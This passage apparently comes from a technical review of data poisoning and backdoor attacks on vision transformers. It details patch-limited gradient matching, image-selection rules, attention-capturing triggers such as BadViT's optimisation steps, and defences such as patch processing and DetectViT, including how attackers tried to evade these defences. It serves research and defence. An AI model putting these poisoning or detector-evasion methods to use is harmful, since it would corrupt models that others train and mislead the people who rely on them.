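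The two rules can disagree even when the attacker only has to choose two patches out of four. In this made-up example, the patches of a 32×32 image run from left to right, with 1 and 2 on top:

| Score | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frog A | 9 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 and 2 |
| Frog B | 1 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 2 and 4 |
| Average | 5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 5 | 1 and 4 |

Under the per-image rule, frog A's mask is p₁ + p₂. This mask is 1 across the top half of the picture, so 1,536 of the picture's 3,072 colour values can change. The averaged rule drops patch 2, although it is one of the two best patches in each frog. Both rules also rely on the slope at the unaltered image, which may be different after 250 updates.

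The third rule uses attention rollout, a way of estimating how much each input token contributes to a later one. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, developed it for text. In the deeper layers of a transformer, every token already contains a mixture of the others, so the attention weights there don't reveal which inputs the prediction depends on. Rollout follows the mixing from the start. For each layer, it averages the attention weights over the heads to get a matrix W, and forms

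A = ½W + ½I.

The identity matrix I is there because each layer adds its result to a token instead of replacing it. Multiplying the matrices of all L layers gives R = A_L ⋯ A₂A₁, and the classification token's row of R has one score for each patch.

Suppose a two-layer model processes an image with two patches. In the first layer, the token for patch 2 attends only to patch 1, and every other token attends only to itself. Patch 2's token then counts as half patch 1 and half patch 2. In the second layer, the classification token attends only to patch 2's token, so it gets half of its content from that token. Each patch scores 0.25, although the classification token never attended to patch 1 directly.

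Peery's formula leaves out the halving, which doesn't affect the order of the scores because it multiplies them all by the same factor. It also leaves out the identity matrix in the first layer, and this omission could change the order.

The evidence that rollout identifies the important inputs is mixed. Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer model to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural, then blanked out one word at a time to see how much the prediction changed. The rank correlation with these changes was 0.71 for rollout and 0.29 for the last layer's attention weights. On a pretrained model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews, they compared rollout with input gradients instead, and the correlation was only 0.13. They warn that the method makes many simplifying assumptions and, in particular, ignores the other parts of each layer. *Interior interpretability with attention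 rollout* (2026) likewise notes that the normalisation steps and the small two-layer networks also transform the tokens, so attention matrices alone can't describe how they evolve.

Rollout also needs a classification token and attention across the whole image. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applies it to a standard vision transformer but not to Swin, which has neither.

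A more basic problem for an attacker is that rollout estimates which patches matter for classifying the frog, regardless of which photo the attacker wants to target. Those patches are not necessarily the ones where a change would best align the training gradient with the attacker's. However, rollout takes only one forward pass per image, while the gradient rules have to differentiate twice.

### Picking the images

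The attacker can pick the frog images at random, as in ordinary gradient matching, or use one of two scores. The "steepest effect" rule scores each image by ‖∇ₓB(xᵢ)‖, the length of the pixel gradient over the whole image. An image scores highest when its alignment with the attacker's goal would change fastest as its pixels are altered.

The "closest gradient" rule is based on gradient aggregated similarity (GAS), which comes from a defence. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, wanted to find the training examples responsible for a suspicious prediction. An existing method saved the model at several checkpoints and added up the inner products of each training example's gradient with the test example's gradient. But examples that the model already fits well have short gradients, so this method can overlook poison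 that the model has learned. GAS replaces each inner product with a cosine:

GAS(x, t) = Σ_c (η_c/b) cos(∇θℓ(x; θ_c), ∇θℓ(t; θ_c)),

where c runs over the checkpoints, η_c is the learning rate and b the batch size. It often found every malicious example without flagging any clean ones.

Peery adapts GAS for the attacker and uses only the final checkpoint, so each frog's score is the cosine between its gradient and a, which equals 1 − B(xᵢ). This selects frogs on which ordinary training already pushes the model towards the attacker's goal. Peery notes that it also makes the poison stand out if the victim checks the data with GAS.

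Both scores treat each frog separately, but the attack matches the *sum* of the frogs' gradients, so a frog with a perfectly aligned but very short gradient adds almost nothing. Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) had already tried selecting images by gradient length in *Sleeper Agent*, which used gradient matching to plant a backdoor in ResNet-18s trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 1% and ε = 16. Choosing the images with the longest parameter gradients, instead of random ones, raised the success rate from 34% to 63%.

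Souri and colleagues raised it further, to 85%, by retraining the surrogate four times on the unfinished poison, which makes the surrogate behave more like a model trained on poison. ACT keeps a single surrogate trained on clean data, so it may not be the strongest attack on DeiT-Ti. Nguyen, Ngoc-Hieu and colleagues (2024) also found in *Wicked Oddities* that choosing images carefully strengthens clean-label backdoors, even when the attacker knows little about the training set.

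### How much of the image has to change?

Peery first tested the patch limits with randomly chosen frog images, using the usual dog photo, a budget of 1% and ε = 32. The larger images are enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures, so they have more patches but no more detail. The thesis doesn't include the selection rules for the 96×96 test.

| Image size | Patches altered | Patch rule | Victims fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
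| 32×32 | 1 of 4 (25%) | Averaged gradient | 0 of 5 |
| 32×32 | 2 of 4 (50%) | Averaged gradient | 0 of 2 |
| 32×32 | 3 of 4 (75%) | Averaged gradient | 5 of 5 |
| 32×32 | 3 of 4 (75%) | Rollout | 2 of 3 |
| 64×64 | 8 of 16 (50%) | Per-image gradient | 0 of 3 |
| 64×64 | 8 of 16 (50%) | Rollout | 0 of 3 |
| 64×64 | 12 of 16 (75%) | Per-image gradient | 3 of 3 |
| 64×64 | 12 of 16 (75%) | Rollout | 4 of 6 |
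| 96×96 | 27 of 36 (75%) | Not stated | 1 of 3 |

The attack fooled none of eight victims when it covered half of each image, and 15 of 20 when it covered three quarters. Peery concludes that the share of the image altered matters more than the number of patches. The results at the two smaller image sizes support this. Altering 3 patches usually worked on 32×32 images, while altering 8 failed on 64×64 images, even though the attacker controlled 6,144 colour values per image instead of 2,304.

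Data augmentation could be part of the reason. The victim randomly crops the training images, which shifts the picture relative to the patch grid. A shift of four pixels across and four down can spread one altered square over four patches. So the number of tokens containing part of the perturbation varies during training, while the altered share of the picture stays roughly the same.

The 96×96 result fits less well, though that model's higher clean accuracy may have made it harder to attack. With only three victims, the result could also be due to chance.

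The total area altered across all the images could also explain the results about equally well. If a half-altered frog counts as half a frog, 500 frogs at 25%, 50% and 75% coverage amount to 125, 250 and 375 whole frogs. The attack failed at the first two levels and usually worked at the third. Peery also tried a 2% budget with rollout. Altering 8 of 16 patches in 1,000 frogs, equal to 500 whole frogs, fooled two of three victims. Altering 4 of 16, equal to 250 whole frogs, fooled none of three.

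Peery says that limiting the number of altered patches weakens the attack more than limiting the number of altered images. A direct test would compare, for example, 500 frog images with half their patches altered and 250 with all their patches altered, but the thesis has no such comparison for random frog images.

### What deliberate choice adds

The main experiment compares four combinations of rules on four target photos, using 64×64 images and a budget of 1%. Each cell gives the number of victims fooled.

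| Limits | Photo → attacker's label | Rollout patches, random images | Rollout patches, steepest effect | Gradient patches, steepest effect | Rollout patches, closest gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 16 patches, ε = 32 | dog → frog | 4 of 6 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| | car → cat | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| | airplane → bird | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| | frog → dog | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
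| 12 of 16 patches, ε = 16 | dog → frog | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| | car → cat | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| | airplane → bird | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| | frog → dog | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 8 of 16 patches, ε = 32 | dog → frog | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| | car → cat | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| | airplane → bird | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
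| | frog → dog | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

With half of each image altered, the attack fooled 5 of 12 victims when the poisoned images were chosen at random and 34 of 36 when the attacker chose them deliberately. The improvement appears on all three photos where the success rate could still rise, so it is the most convincing result of the thesis. An attack can therefore succeed when only half of each image is altered, despite the failures with randomly chosen frog images.

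The experiment doesn't show which image rule is better. Across the three sets of limits, the steepest-effect rule fooled 34 of 36 victims with either patch rule, and the closest-gradient rule fooled 35 of 36. Peery favours the closest-gradient rule because it usually reached a lower attacker's loss. In the thesis's table, its loss was lower than that of either version of the steepest-effect rule in five of the seven settings where the losses differed, although the thesis counts four of six for one of these comparisons. If the rules were equally good, the closest-gradient rule would still have the lower loss in five or more of seven settings about 23% of the time.

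The earlier test with 50 fully altered frogs is better evidence for the closest-gradient rule, which was the only rule that worked there and fooled all three victims. That test also gives some support to the claim that limiting the altered patches weakens the attack more than limiting the altered images, since 500 half-altered frogs chosen by the same rule fooled only two of the three victims.

It is less clear whether the patch rules help, because none of the experiments compared choosing patches by rollout or gradient with choosing them at random. Peery's summary says that rollout helps make up for the patch limit, but supporting that claim would require this comparison.

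The samples are also small. The three victims in each cell all trained on the same poison, so each cell tests only one attack. An attack that works half the time would still fool all three victims in one case out of eight. Every attack at this image size also used the same surrogate, so if that surrogate happened to be an unusually good or bad match for the victims, it would affect the whole table.

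### Why are some photos easier to poison?

The choice of photo mattered as much as some of the attack's settings. With random images and the two tighter sets of limits, the attack fooled all six victims on the frog photo and none of six on the dog photo. The thesis text describes the frog photo as hard to attack with 8 patches, but its table shows three successes out of three. The frog and dog attacks used the same two classes in opposite directions, so the difference between them can't be explained by a possibility Peery considered, that the attack works better when the two classes look less alike, as with cars and cats.

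A larger study found similar variation between photos of the same class. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025), Xu, Zhang and colleagues ran gradient matching with a 1% budget on 100 CIFAR-10 photos of airplanes, targeting each of the nine other classes for each photo. They trained eight ResNet-18s from scratch for each of the 900 attacks. The average success rate was 79%, but few attacks were close to the average. About 59% of the attacks succeeded every time, and 17% succeeded less than 40% of the time.

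Xu and colleagues suspected that a photo is hard to poison if clean models classify it correctly throughout training. To measure this, they trained M clean models for N epochs each and recorded how often the photo got the right label:

EPA(x) = (1/MN) Σₘ Σₙ 1[fₘ,ₙ(x) = y].

EPA stands for ergodic prediction accuracy, and the bracket counts 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. With 100 models and 40 epochs, each photo's score is based on 4,000 predictions. Attacks on the 50 airplane photos with the highest scores succeeded 47% of the time, compared with 94% for the 50 lowest. Part of the gap arises because clean models already misclassify many of the low-scoring photos. One car photo, for instance, got the right label in under 3% of the predictions.

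The finished model's confidence in an image could not replace the image's training history as a guide to how easy it was to attack. In one test, two groups of airplane photos both had an average confidence above 99.8%, but the attack succeeded on 47% of one group and 91% of the other, which had been less stable during training.

Xu and colleagues also propose a measure that needs only the trained model's weights. It asks how large a single gradient step on the target photo, with the attacker's label, must be to change the prediction:

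distance = min{η > 0 : f(t; θ − η∇θℓ(t, frog)) = frog}.

This imitates training on a mislabelled copy of the photo. Unlike EPA, it can distinguish between wrong labels for the same photo. For ships, the hardest label had an average distance of 0.119 and a 67% success rate, while the easiest had an average distance of 0.085 and a 93% success rate. For horses, however, the relationship was reversed. Computing the distance for all nine labels takes about 1.3 seconds per photo, so someone who has fine-tuned a public encoder could screen the images that matter most to them.

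The most stable photos remained hard to attack even with a larger budget. For ten of them, raising the budget from 1% to 5% increased the success rate only from 64% to 73%. The gap between stable and unstable photos was widest at small budgets. For dog photos, the success rates were 96% for stable photos and 99% for unstable ones at a budget of 1%, but 26% and 66% at 0.1%.

Stability during training also mattered when the victim trained only a linear classifier on a frozen ResNet-18. Bullseye Polytope, the feature-collision attack that surrounds the target with poisons, succeeded on 50% of the stable photos and 95% of the unstable ones.

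EPA is still only a rough guide. In a random sample of 200 airplane photos, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.14, so it is a weak predictor for a typical photo despite the large differences between the extremes. It also failed to predict success on TinyImageNet. Xu and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, because the dataset has only 500 training images per class.

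All the classifiers in the study were convolutional, and nobody seems to have repeated it on a vision transformer. If DeiT-Ti behaves similarly, four photos are far too few to estimate its average vulnerability. Peery's frog photo may be unstable, and several clean training runs would be enough to check this.

### Does a mask save computation?

Peery presents the patch limit as a way to reduce the computation an attack needs, but admits at the end of the thesis that the code didn't achieve the speed-up. The method itself is part of the problem, because masking pixels removes very little of that computation.

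Each time the attacker updates the poison, they have to pass the whole frog image through all twelve layers, because the victim will train on the whole image. They then need the gradient for every parameter, which also depends on the unaltered patches, and have to differentiate that gradient again. They can skip the patches outside the mask only in the last step, when converting gradients at the patch embeddings into gradients at the pixels.

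In DeiT-Ti, this last step takes two products with 192 × 768 matrices for each patch, or about 0.3 million multiplications. In a single forward pass, the matrix products in the layers alone take about 5.3 million multiplications per token, and one update of the poison takes as much computation as several forward passes. Masking half the patches would therefore save less than 1% of the computation.

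The memory saving is also small. For 500 images of 64×64 pixels, the perturbations take up 25 MB at 4 bytes per value, so masking half of them saves about 12 MB. Most of the memory goes to the intermediate results for every token in every layer, which the mask doesn't change. Peery reports often running out of memory without patch limits. Image size may explain this, since some of the unmasked attacks used 384×384 images with 576 patches, while the masked ones used at most 36 patches.

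To save much computation, the attacker would have to drop the unaltered tokens from the surrogate's computation entirely. Keeping half of the 196 patches in a 224×224 image would halve the work in layers that process each token separately and cut the number of attention weights to about a quarter. But the surrogate would then compute the poison's gradient from only half of the image, while the victim trains on whole images. No one has tested whether a poison that matches the attacker's gradient under these conditions would still work.

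The attacker can't compute the tokens for unaltered patches once and reuse them. After the first layer's attention, every token can contain information from the altered patches, so all the tokens change whenever the poison does.

Altering fewer images, unlike altering fewer patches, saves computation because the attacker processes only the poisoned images at each update. With Geiping and colleagues' settings, poisoning 50 frog images instead of 500 cuts the work from 1 million image evaluations to 100,000. Scoring all 5,000 frog images with the closest-gradient rule adds only 5,000 ordinary gradient computations. Since 50 well-chosen images can be enough, selecting images can reduce computation roughly tenfold.

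### Masks that hide the changes

A mask can also make poison harder to see. Guo, Qin and colleagues use one in *CBV* (2026), a clean-label backdoor attack on models that describe images or answer questions about them. They observe that earlier attacks leave visible specks in the background even when every colour value stays within a tight bound. Their mask limits changes to the parts of the image that matter most to a surrogate classifier.

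Guo and colleagues find these parts with Grad-CAM, a method for convolutional networks. It takes the feature maps of a convolutional layer and weights each one by the average gradient of the chosen class's score with respect to that map. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero to produce a heatmap. They enlarge the heatmap to the size of the image and convert it into a mask by keeping every pixel above a threshold. An image generator then redraws the area inside the mask, with no limit on the size of the changes, while the pixels outside it stay the same.

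The poisoned images scored 0.71 for structural similarity to the originals with the mask and 0.55 without it, where 1 means identical. This kind of mask can follow the outline of an object, whereas Peery's masks consist of 16-pixel squares. When one patch of a 32×32 image was altered, Peery could see a slight discolouration in that quarter of the picture. A perturbation confined to square patches may therefore be easier to notice than one spread over the whole image.

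Guo and colleagues also generate each poisoned image in 29 seconds, compared with 185 to 218 seconds for the other attacks they timed. They attribute this to running the image generator once instead of optimising the pixels over many steps, so it is not evidence that masks save time. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on all four models they tested. They compared only the appearance of the images with and without the mask, so their results don't show how much keeping the changes out of the background reduces the attack's success rate.

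## How do patch triggers exploit attention?

Because a backdoor's trigger is present at test time, the attacker doesn't have to target one photo in advance. The model only has to learn to associate the trigger with the label "frog", which is much easier than learning to misclassify an unaltered dog photo.

The mathematics is simpler too. Write x̂ for an image with the trigger added, and suppose the attacker changes the labels of the poisoned images to "frog". The victim then minimises

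Σ ℓ(x, y) over the clean images + Σ ℓ(x̂, frog) over the poisoned ones.

The second sum is the attacker's own loss, measured on training images instead of test images. The victim's training lowers it directly, so the attacker doesn't need metagradients or gradient matching. Even a plain white square can serve as the trigger. But some triggers need far less poison than others, and the best ones for vision transformers exploit attention.

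### How one patch can win the attention

A 16×16 trigger that exactly covers one patch lets the attacker choose every colour value that goes into one token. If the trigger moves eight pixels across and eight down, it covers a quarter of each of four patches, and the rest of each patch varies from image to image.

If the keys of all 197 tokens in a 224×224 image match the classification token's query equally well, each token gets a weight of 1/197, or 0.5%. If the trigger's score is higher than all the others by s, its weight is

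eˢ / (eˢ + 196).

In a vision transformer with 197 tokens, suppose the trigger patch's attention score before softmax is 5 higher than every other token's. The trigger then gets 43% of the classification token's attention in an attention head. If its score is 8 higher, it gets 94%, so nearly everything the classification token receives from that head comes from the trigger patch.

*Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) explains why a single patch can draw attention from many tokens at once. The queries in a layer can form one cluster and the keys another, some distance away. Moving one key towards the queries then makes it the best match for almost all of them. Large weights help the attack because they amplify small changes to the input. The largest singular value of the matrix that compares queries with keys is about 0.8 in the first layer of an untrained Base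 model, 61 in a trained one and 175 in the DeiT version.

"Give Me Your Attention" (Lovisotto et al., 2022) describes an attack in which a small patch draws a vision transformer's attention to itself. The attack changes only test images, so it isn't poisoning. With a patch covering 0.5% of the image, it lowered a vision transformer's accuracy on ImageNet to as little as 0%. The paper also reports that ordinary gradient attacks mostly miss this weakness. In the models tested, the part of the gradient that passes through the attention weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the part that passes through the values. An attacker who wants to capture attention is therefore better off optimising for it directly.

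In a model with a backdoor, the trigger's effect moves from the patches to the classification token. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, averaged the difference between a Base model's activations with and without the trigger. Adding this average to a clean image's classification token did almost nothing in the early layers, but its effect rose sharply over two or three layers, at a depth that depended on the attack. Adding it to all the tokens worked from the earliest layers for triggers with a fixed pattern.

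### BadViT: a trigger built to attract attention

Later work on patch triggers mostly builds on BadViT, which Yuan, Zhou and colleagues presented in *You Are Catching My Attention* at CVPR 2023. DBIA, a 2021 attack, had also steered attention to its trigger, but it implanted the backdoor in chosen neurons. The BadViT attacker knows the pretrained model and part of its training data, and supplies poisoned images and labels, but can't change how the victim trains. BadViT is therefore a data poisoning attack, and its main version uses false labels.

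The attacker computes the trigger before any poisoned training takes place:

1. Fill one patch, in the top left corner by default, with random noise.
2. Paste it onto training images, and measure the average attention Cₗ that the patch receives in each layer l of the pretrained model.
3. Change the noise to reduce −Σₗ log Cₗ, and repeat for 20 passes through the training set.
4. Paste the finished trigger onto the images to be poisoned, and label them all "bullfrog".

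The logarithm is steepest near zero, so the attacker gets a strong gradient even if the patch attracts almost no attention at first.

Yuan and colleagues poisoned 10% of ImageNet and fine-tuned three sizes of DeiT for one epoch. The attack succeeded every time on all three. Clean accuracy changed by less than a point, from 72.0% to 72.2% for DeiT-Ti, from 79.7% to 79.2% for DeiT-Small and from 81.7% to 81.0% for DeiT-Base. After ten epochs, the attack still worked but clean accuracy fell by 4 to 7 points, which a victim might well notice.

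The optimised trigger matters most when there is little poison. This table shows the attack success rate on DeiT-Ti:

| Share of ImageNet poisoned | BadViT trigger | White square |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 96.3% |
| 2% | 100% | 94.2% |
| 1% | 100% | 0.02% |
| 0.2% | 95.3% | 0.02% |

Even the lowest budget is about 2,600 images. The white square might also have done better at 1% if the victim had trained for more than one epoch. Karayalçin and colleagues report that some Base models with ordinary triggers reached success rates of only 40–70% at that budget, so a low poison rate does seem to hinder triggers not optimised for the model.

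BadViT also has a clean-label version, in which the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class. Yuan and colleagues reused their trigger from ImageNet, gave DeiT-Ti a new output layer and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 for two epochs. At the lowest poison rate they tried, 0.1, the attack succeeded 95.7% of the time, with a clean accuracy of 93.9%. This rate appears to be a share of the target class, because they also tested a rate of 1.0, where accuracy fell by about a tenth. If so, the 0.1 rate amounts to 500 altered images, which changed the label of almost any image with the trigger. Peery's dog-and-frog attack used the same number to change the label of one photo.

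A fainter version of the trigger succeeded 98% of the time at its tightest perturbation bound. Stronger triggers also worked on models trained on faint ones, but the reverse usually failed. An attacker can therefore hide a faint pattern in the training data and use a more visible one at test time.

Other researchers have found that attacks that alter only the training data work on transformers. *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2022) reports success with BadNets, which pastes a simple pattern onto images and changes their labels, and with a method that hides the trigger during training. *Megatron* (2024) describes a clean-label attack that optimises its trigger using two loss terms specific to transformers.

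### Are convolutional networks any safer?

Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned DeiT and ResNet models for one epoch each, using the same poisoned data and learning rate. The models had different pretraining recipes, so the comparison is only partly controlled. They poisoned 10% of ImageNet with either a white square or a faint picture of Hello Kitty blended into the whole image. At test time, they blended the picture in more strongly, at 20%.

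| Trigger | DeiT-Ti | DeiT-Small | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square covering one patch | 96.3% | 96.3% | 91.5% | 94.1% |
| Square shifted by half a patch | 91.1% | 94.0% | 92.4% | 94.6% |
| Picture blended at 2% | 21.2% | 21.6% | 94.8% | 94.7% |
| Picture blended at 4% | 91.5% | 94.8% | 99.2% | 99.9% |

Aligning the square with a patch helped against both transformers but made no useful difference against the ResNets, as one would expect if the patch grid is responsible. However, the gain was only two to five points. The architectures differed much more on the faintest blended picture, which the transformers resisted.

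Doan, Lao and colleagues, in *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing*, came closer to a fair comparison by pretraining all their models on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, and fine-tuning them on the same three datasets with less than 10% of the data poisoned. A simple patch trigger succeeded 96–98% of the time on a standard vision transformer and 95–97% on BiT, a large convolutional network. With the same pretraining data, architecture therefore made little difference to how often the simple patch trigger worked.

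### When the attacker also trains the model

*Attention-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Wang, Wang and Jing, AAAI 2025) presents AIBA, an attack in which the attacker trains the model and then publishes it for others to download. The victim never trains on the poisoned data, so this is not data poisoning in the sense used here. It is still a useful comparison because it shows how much an attacker gains by controlling the training.

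AIBA uses attention rollout to find the 24 patches in each image that already receive the most attention, and adds the same faint pattern φ to all of them. The attacker then looks for a model θ and a pattern φ that solve

minimise α·L_clean(θ) + β·L_backdoor(θ, φ*) over θ,

where φ* minimises L_backdoor(θ, φ) over φ within the perturbation bound.

This is a bilevel problem, like the one behind the dog photo, but it is much easier because the attacker controls both levels and uses both to lower the backdoor loss. For each batch of images, the attacker can update the pattern once and then the model once. The attack doesn't have to survive a later training run by someone else, so the attacker doesn't need to differentiate through training.

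AIBA succeeded at least 99.9% of the time on ImageNet against the Base vision transformer and three sizes of DeiT, with 10% of the images poisoned, ε = 4 and one epoch of fine-tuning. Clean accuracy fell by 0.2 to 0.4 points. The results on CIFAR-10 were similar. In *An Effective and Resilient Backdoor Attack Framework against Deep Neural Networks*, Gong, Tian and colleagues (2024) also alternate between updating the trigger and updating the model. Their attacker is a cloud company that a customer pays to train a model.

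*PASTA* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) also removes the requirement that the trigger appear where the model learned it. The researchers first trained a Base vision transformer with a faint pattern in the centre of the image, then tested the pattern in each of the 196 patches. The average success rate was 80%, partly because a pattern shifts a patch's embedding by the same amount wherever it appears, and only the position embedding differs.

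Not every trigger can move this freely. In the same work, a BadNets trigger the size of one patch averaged only 1–15% across positions. Liu and colleagues also tested a convolutional network, whose trigger stopped working after a shift of a few pixels. This isn't a fair test of the two architectures, because the convolutional network was small and trained on CIFAR-10, while the transformer was large and pretrained, and its trigger moved in whole patches.

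To make the trigger work everywhere, PASTA places it in one of nine positions in each poisoned image and alternates between updating the trigger and updating the model. The attacker again controls the whole of training. Averaged over all positions, the attack succeeded 97.7% of the time on ImageNet with 1% poison, and at least 98.9% of the time on three smaller datasets with 2%. Clean accuracy on ImageNet fell from 77.3% to 73.4%. (The text gives the largest drop as 2.96 points, but the results table implies 3.96.)

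Liu and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 45% across positions for earlier patch attacks, but results varied widely between attacks. BadViT's visible trigger achieved at least 99.8% on all four datasets. PASTA adds a trigger that works in any patch while remaining hard to see.

| | BadViT | AIBA | PASTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker controls | Data only | Data and training | Data and training |
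| Model, on ImageNet | DeiT-Base | DeiT-Base | Base vision transformer |
| Images poisoned | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Attack success rate | 100% | 99.97% | 99.6% in one position, 97.7% on average |
| Clean accuracy | 81.7% → 81.0% | 81.8% → 81.5% | 77.3% → 73.4% |

AIBA and PASTA also keep the model's attention close to normal, and detectors often missed them in their designers' tests.

### Dropping and shuffling patches

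A trigger that depends on one patch stops working when that patch is missing. Doan and colleagues built a defence on this in 2023. They found that removing almost half of each clean CIFAR-10 image only slightly reduced a vision transformer's accuracy, while removing only a little made a patch trigger much less reliable. Triggers spread over the whole image, by contrast, still worked when the patches were shuffled, but the model could no longer recognise clean images.

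The defence uses both effects. It classifies many altered copies of each incoming image, some with patches missing and some with patches shuffled, and counts how often the label changes. It flags the image if dropping patches changes the label unusually often or if shuffling them changes it unusually rarely. The defender sets these thresholds at the 90th and 10th percentiles, respectively, of the counts for clean images.

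For a standard vision transformer, the results were:

| Dataset | Patch trigger detected | False alarms | Blended trigger detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.1% | 0.5% | 90.0% | 16.8% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 94.9% | 1.2% | 84.1% | 4.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 95.8% | 35.3% | 90.9% | 12.3% |

Doan and colleagues write that the defence wrongly flags less than 3% of clean images in the patch-trigger test, but their own figure for TinyImageNet is 35%. The defence's two thresholds, as set, should together flag at most about 20% of clean images, so the 35% is also hard to explain.

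They also used the method to clean a poisoned training set. They trained a model for 50 epochs, used it to find suspicious images, removed them and trained again. On CIFAR-10, the success rate of the patch trigger fell to 10%, which is chance level for ten classes, and clean accuracy stayed at 98.9%. This version addresses data poisoning directly, but it requires training twice.

The evidence on whether patch processing can detect BadViT is contradictory. Yuan and colleagues found that patch dropping on ImageNet flagged clean images about as often as images with the trigger. In a 2026 retest on a different dataset, patch processing detected 90.6% of BadViT's triggers with 18.4% false alarms.

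A simpler defence covers the most-attended patch with a black square and classifies the image again. *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* proposes this because attention maps tend to reveal the trigger in transformers. The defence doubles the computation for each image, lowers clean accuracy and requires guessing the trigger's size. In Liu and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, it reduced the success rate of BadNets from 99.9% to 3.0%, but reduced BadViT's only from 99.9% to 98.4%.

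### Comparing the attention heads

*DetectViT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a detector that examines attention weights. On a clean image, different heads tend to attend to different places. A strong patch trigger makes them all attend to the same spot, while a faint trigger spread over the whole image affects some heads more than others.

DetectViT computes a score for each of these patterns from the classification token's attention to the patches:

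- **Agreement.** For each pair of heads in a layer, take the cosine similarity of their attention weights, and average over all pairs. Two heads that attend to the same single patch score 1, and two that attend to entirely different patches score 0.
- **Uneven concentration.** Compute the entropy of each head's attention, which is low when the head focuses on a few patches, and take the variance across heads.

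Each score is the highest value across all layers. The detector flags an image if either score is more than three standard deviations above the mean for a set of clean images. By default, this set contains 128 nature photos unrelated to the victim's task.

Huang and colleagues compared the detector with patch processing on four attacks. TrojViT uses several patches and changes the model's weights, while BadCLIP and BadVision plant backdoors in pretrained encoders. False alarm rates are in brackets.

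| Attack | Model | DetectViT | Patch processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | DeiT-Ti | 100% (1.6%) | 90.6% (18.4%) |
| TrojViT | DeiT-Small | 90.8% (5.9%) | 87.6% (21.4%) |
| BadCLIP | CLIP | 100% (0.2%) | 87.0% (26.8%) |
| BadVision | LLaVA-1.5, which writes captions | 96.0% (3.0%) | Needs class labels |

In a separate test with a clean-label attack, DetectViT found 94.0% of the triggers with 6.5% false alarms, while patch processing found none. DetectViT also takes almost no extra time because the model already computes the attention weights.

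Even a false alarm rate of 1.6% can be a problem if attacks are rare. In the tests, one image in 20 contained a trigger. If only one in 10,000 does, the defender gets about 160 false alarms for each image with a trigger. The false alarm rate also depends on which clean images the defender uses to set the thresholds. With 128 food photos instead of nature photos, it rose to 9.4% for BadViT and 11.8% for TrojViT.

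Huang and colleagues also tested attackers who trained the model to keep both scores low. BadViT remained fully detectable, and its clean accuracy fell from 83% to 41%. BadCLIP and BadVision escaped detection almost completely, but their success rates fell to 15% and 11%. However, a version of BadVision that suppressed only the second score still worked 35% of the time and was never detected, so Huang and colleagues go too far in concluding that an attacker can't suppress these signals without destroying the attack.

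The detector's evaluation didn't include AIBA or PASTA, the two attacks designed to keep attention looking normal. The detector needs a classification token, so it can't run unchanged on Swin or SigLIP. It also can't be expected to find the unaltered target photo in a targeted attack, because that photo contains no trigger to attract attention heads.

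## Can a clean encoder be undermined by the data it is adapted to?

If a victim downloads a trustworthy encoder, freezes it and trains only a linear classifier, the attacker can corrupt only that classifier. Poison can still move its decision boundary, which is how feature collision gets one chosen photo misclassified. Lowering accuracy on thousands of photos at once is harder, because the poison has to shift the boundaries between many classes while the clean training images counteract it.

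The main study of this problem is *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, by Lu, Yang, Kamath and Yu. Most of its experiments used ResNets, but one repeated the attacks on a Base vision transformer.

### An easy problem inside a hard one

Write φ(x) for the feature vector of an image x, and W for the classifier's weights. The victim minimises

Σ ℓ(Wφ(x), y) over the clean images + Σ ℓ(Wφ(x′), y′) over the poisoned ones

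by changing W alone. The attacker chooses the poisoned images x′ to make the resulting classifier's loss on clean held-out images as large as possible.

The victim's loss is convex in W and, with a little weight decay, has a single minimum, so victims that train for long enough end up with nearly the same classifier whatever their random seeds. An attacker who computes metagradients through full training cannot assume that different seeds will lead to nearly the same classifier.

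The computation also shrinks. With ten classes, the classifier on a Base vision transformer has 7,690 parameters, compared with 86 million in the whole model. The attacker can pass CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images through the encoder once, store the feature vectors in about 150 MB, and train as many surrogate classifiers on them as they like. (If the victim randomly crops or flips the images, the features vary and the attacker has to compute more of them.)

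The attacker's problem remains hard because the victim trains on images. After finding a useful feature vector, the attacker still has to find an image that the encoder maps to it. This requires highly non-convex optimization through the whole encoder, and the image should also look normal.

### Choosing the damage in advance

The study adapts two attacks that three of its researchers had designed for models trained from scratch. In both, the attacker adds new images instead of altering existing ones, so a 3% budget means three poisoned images for every 100 clean ones.

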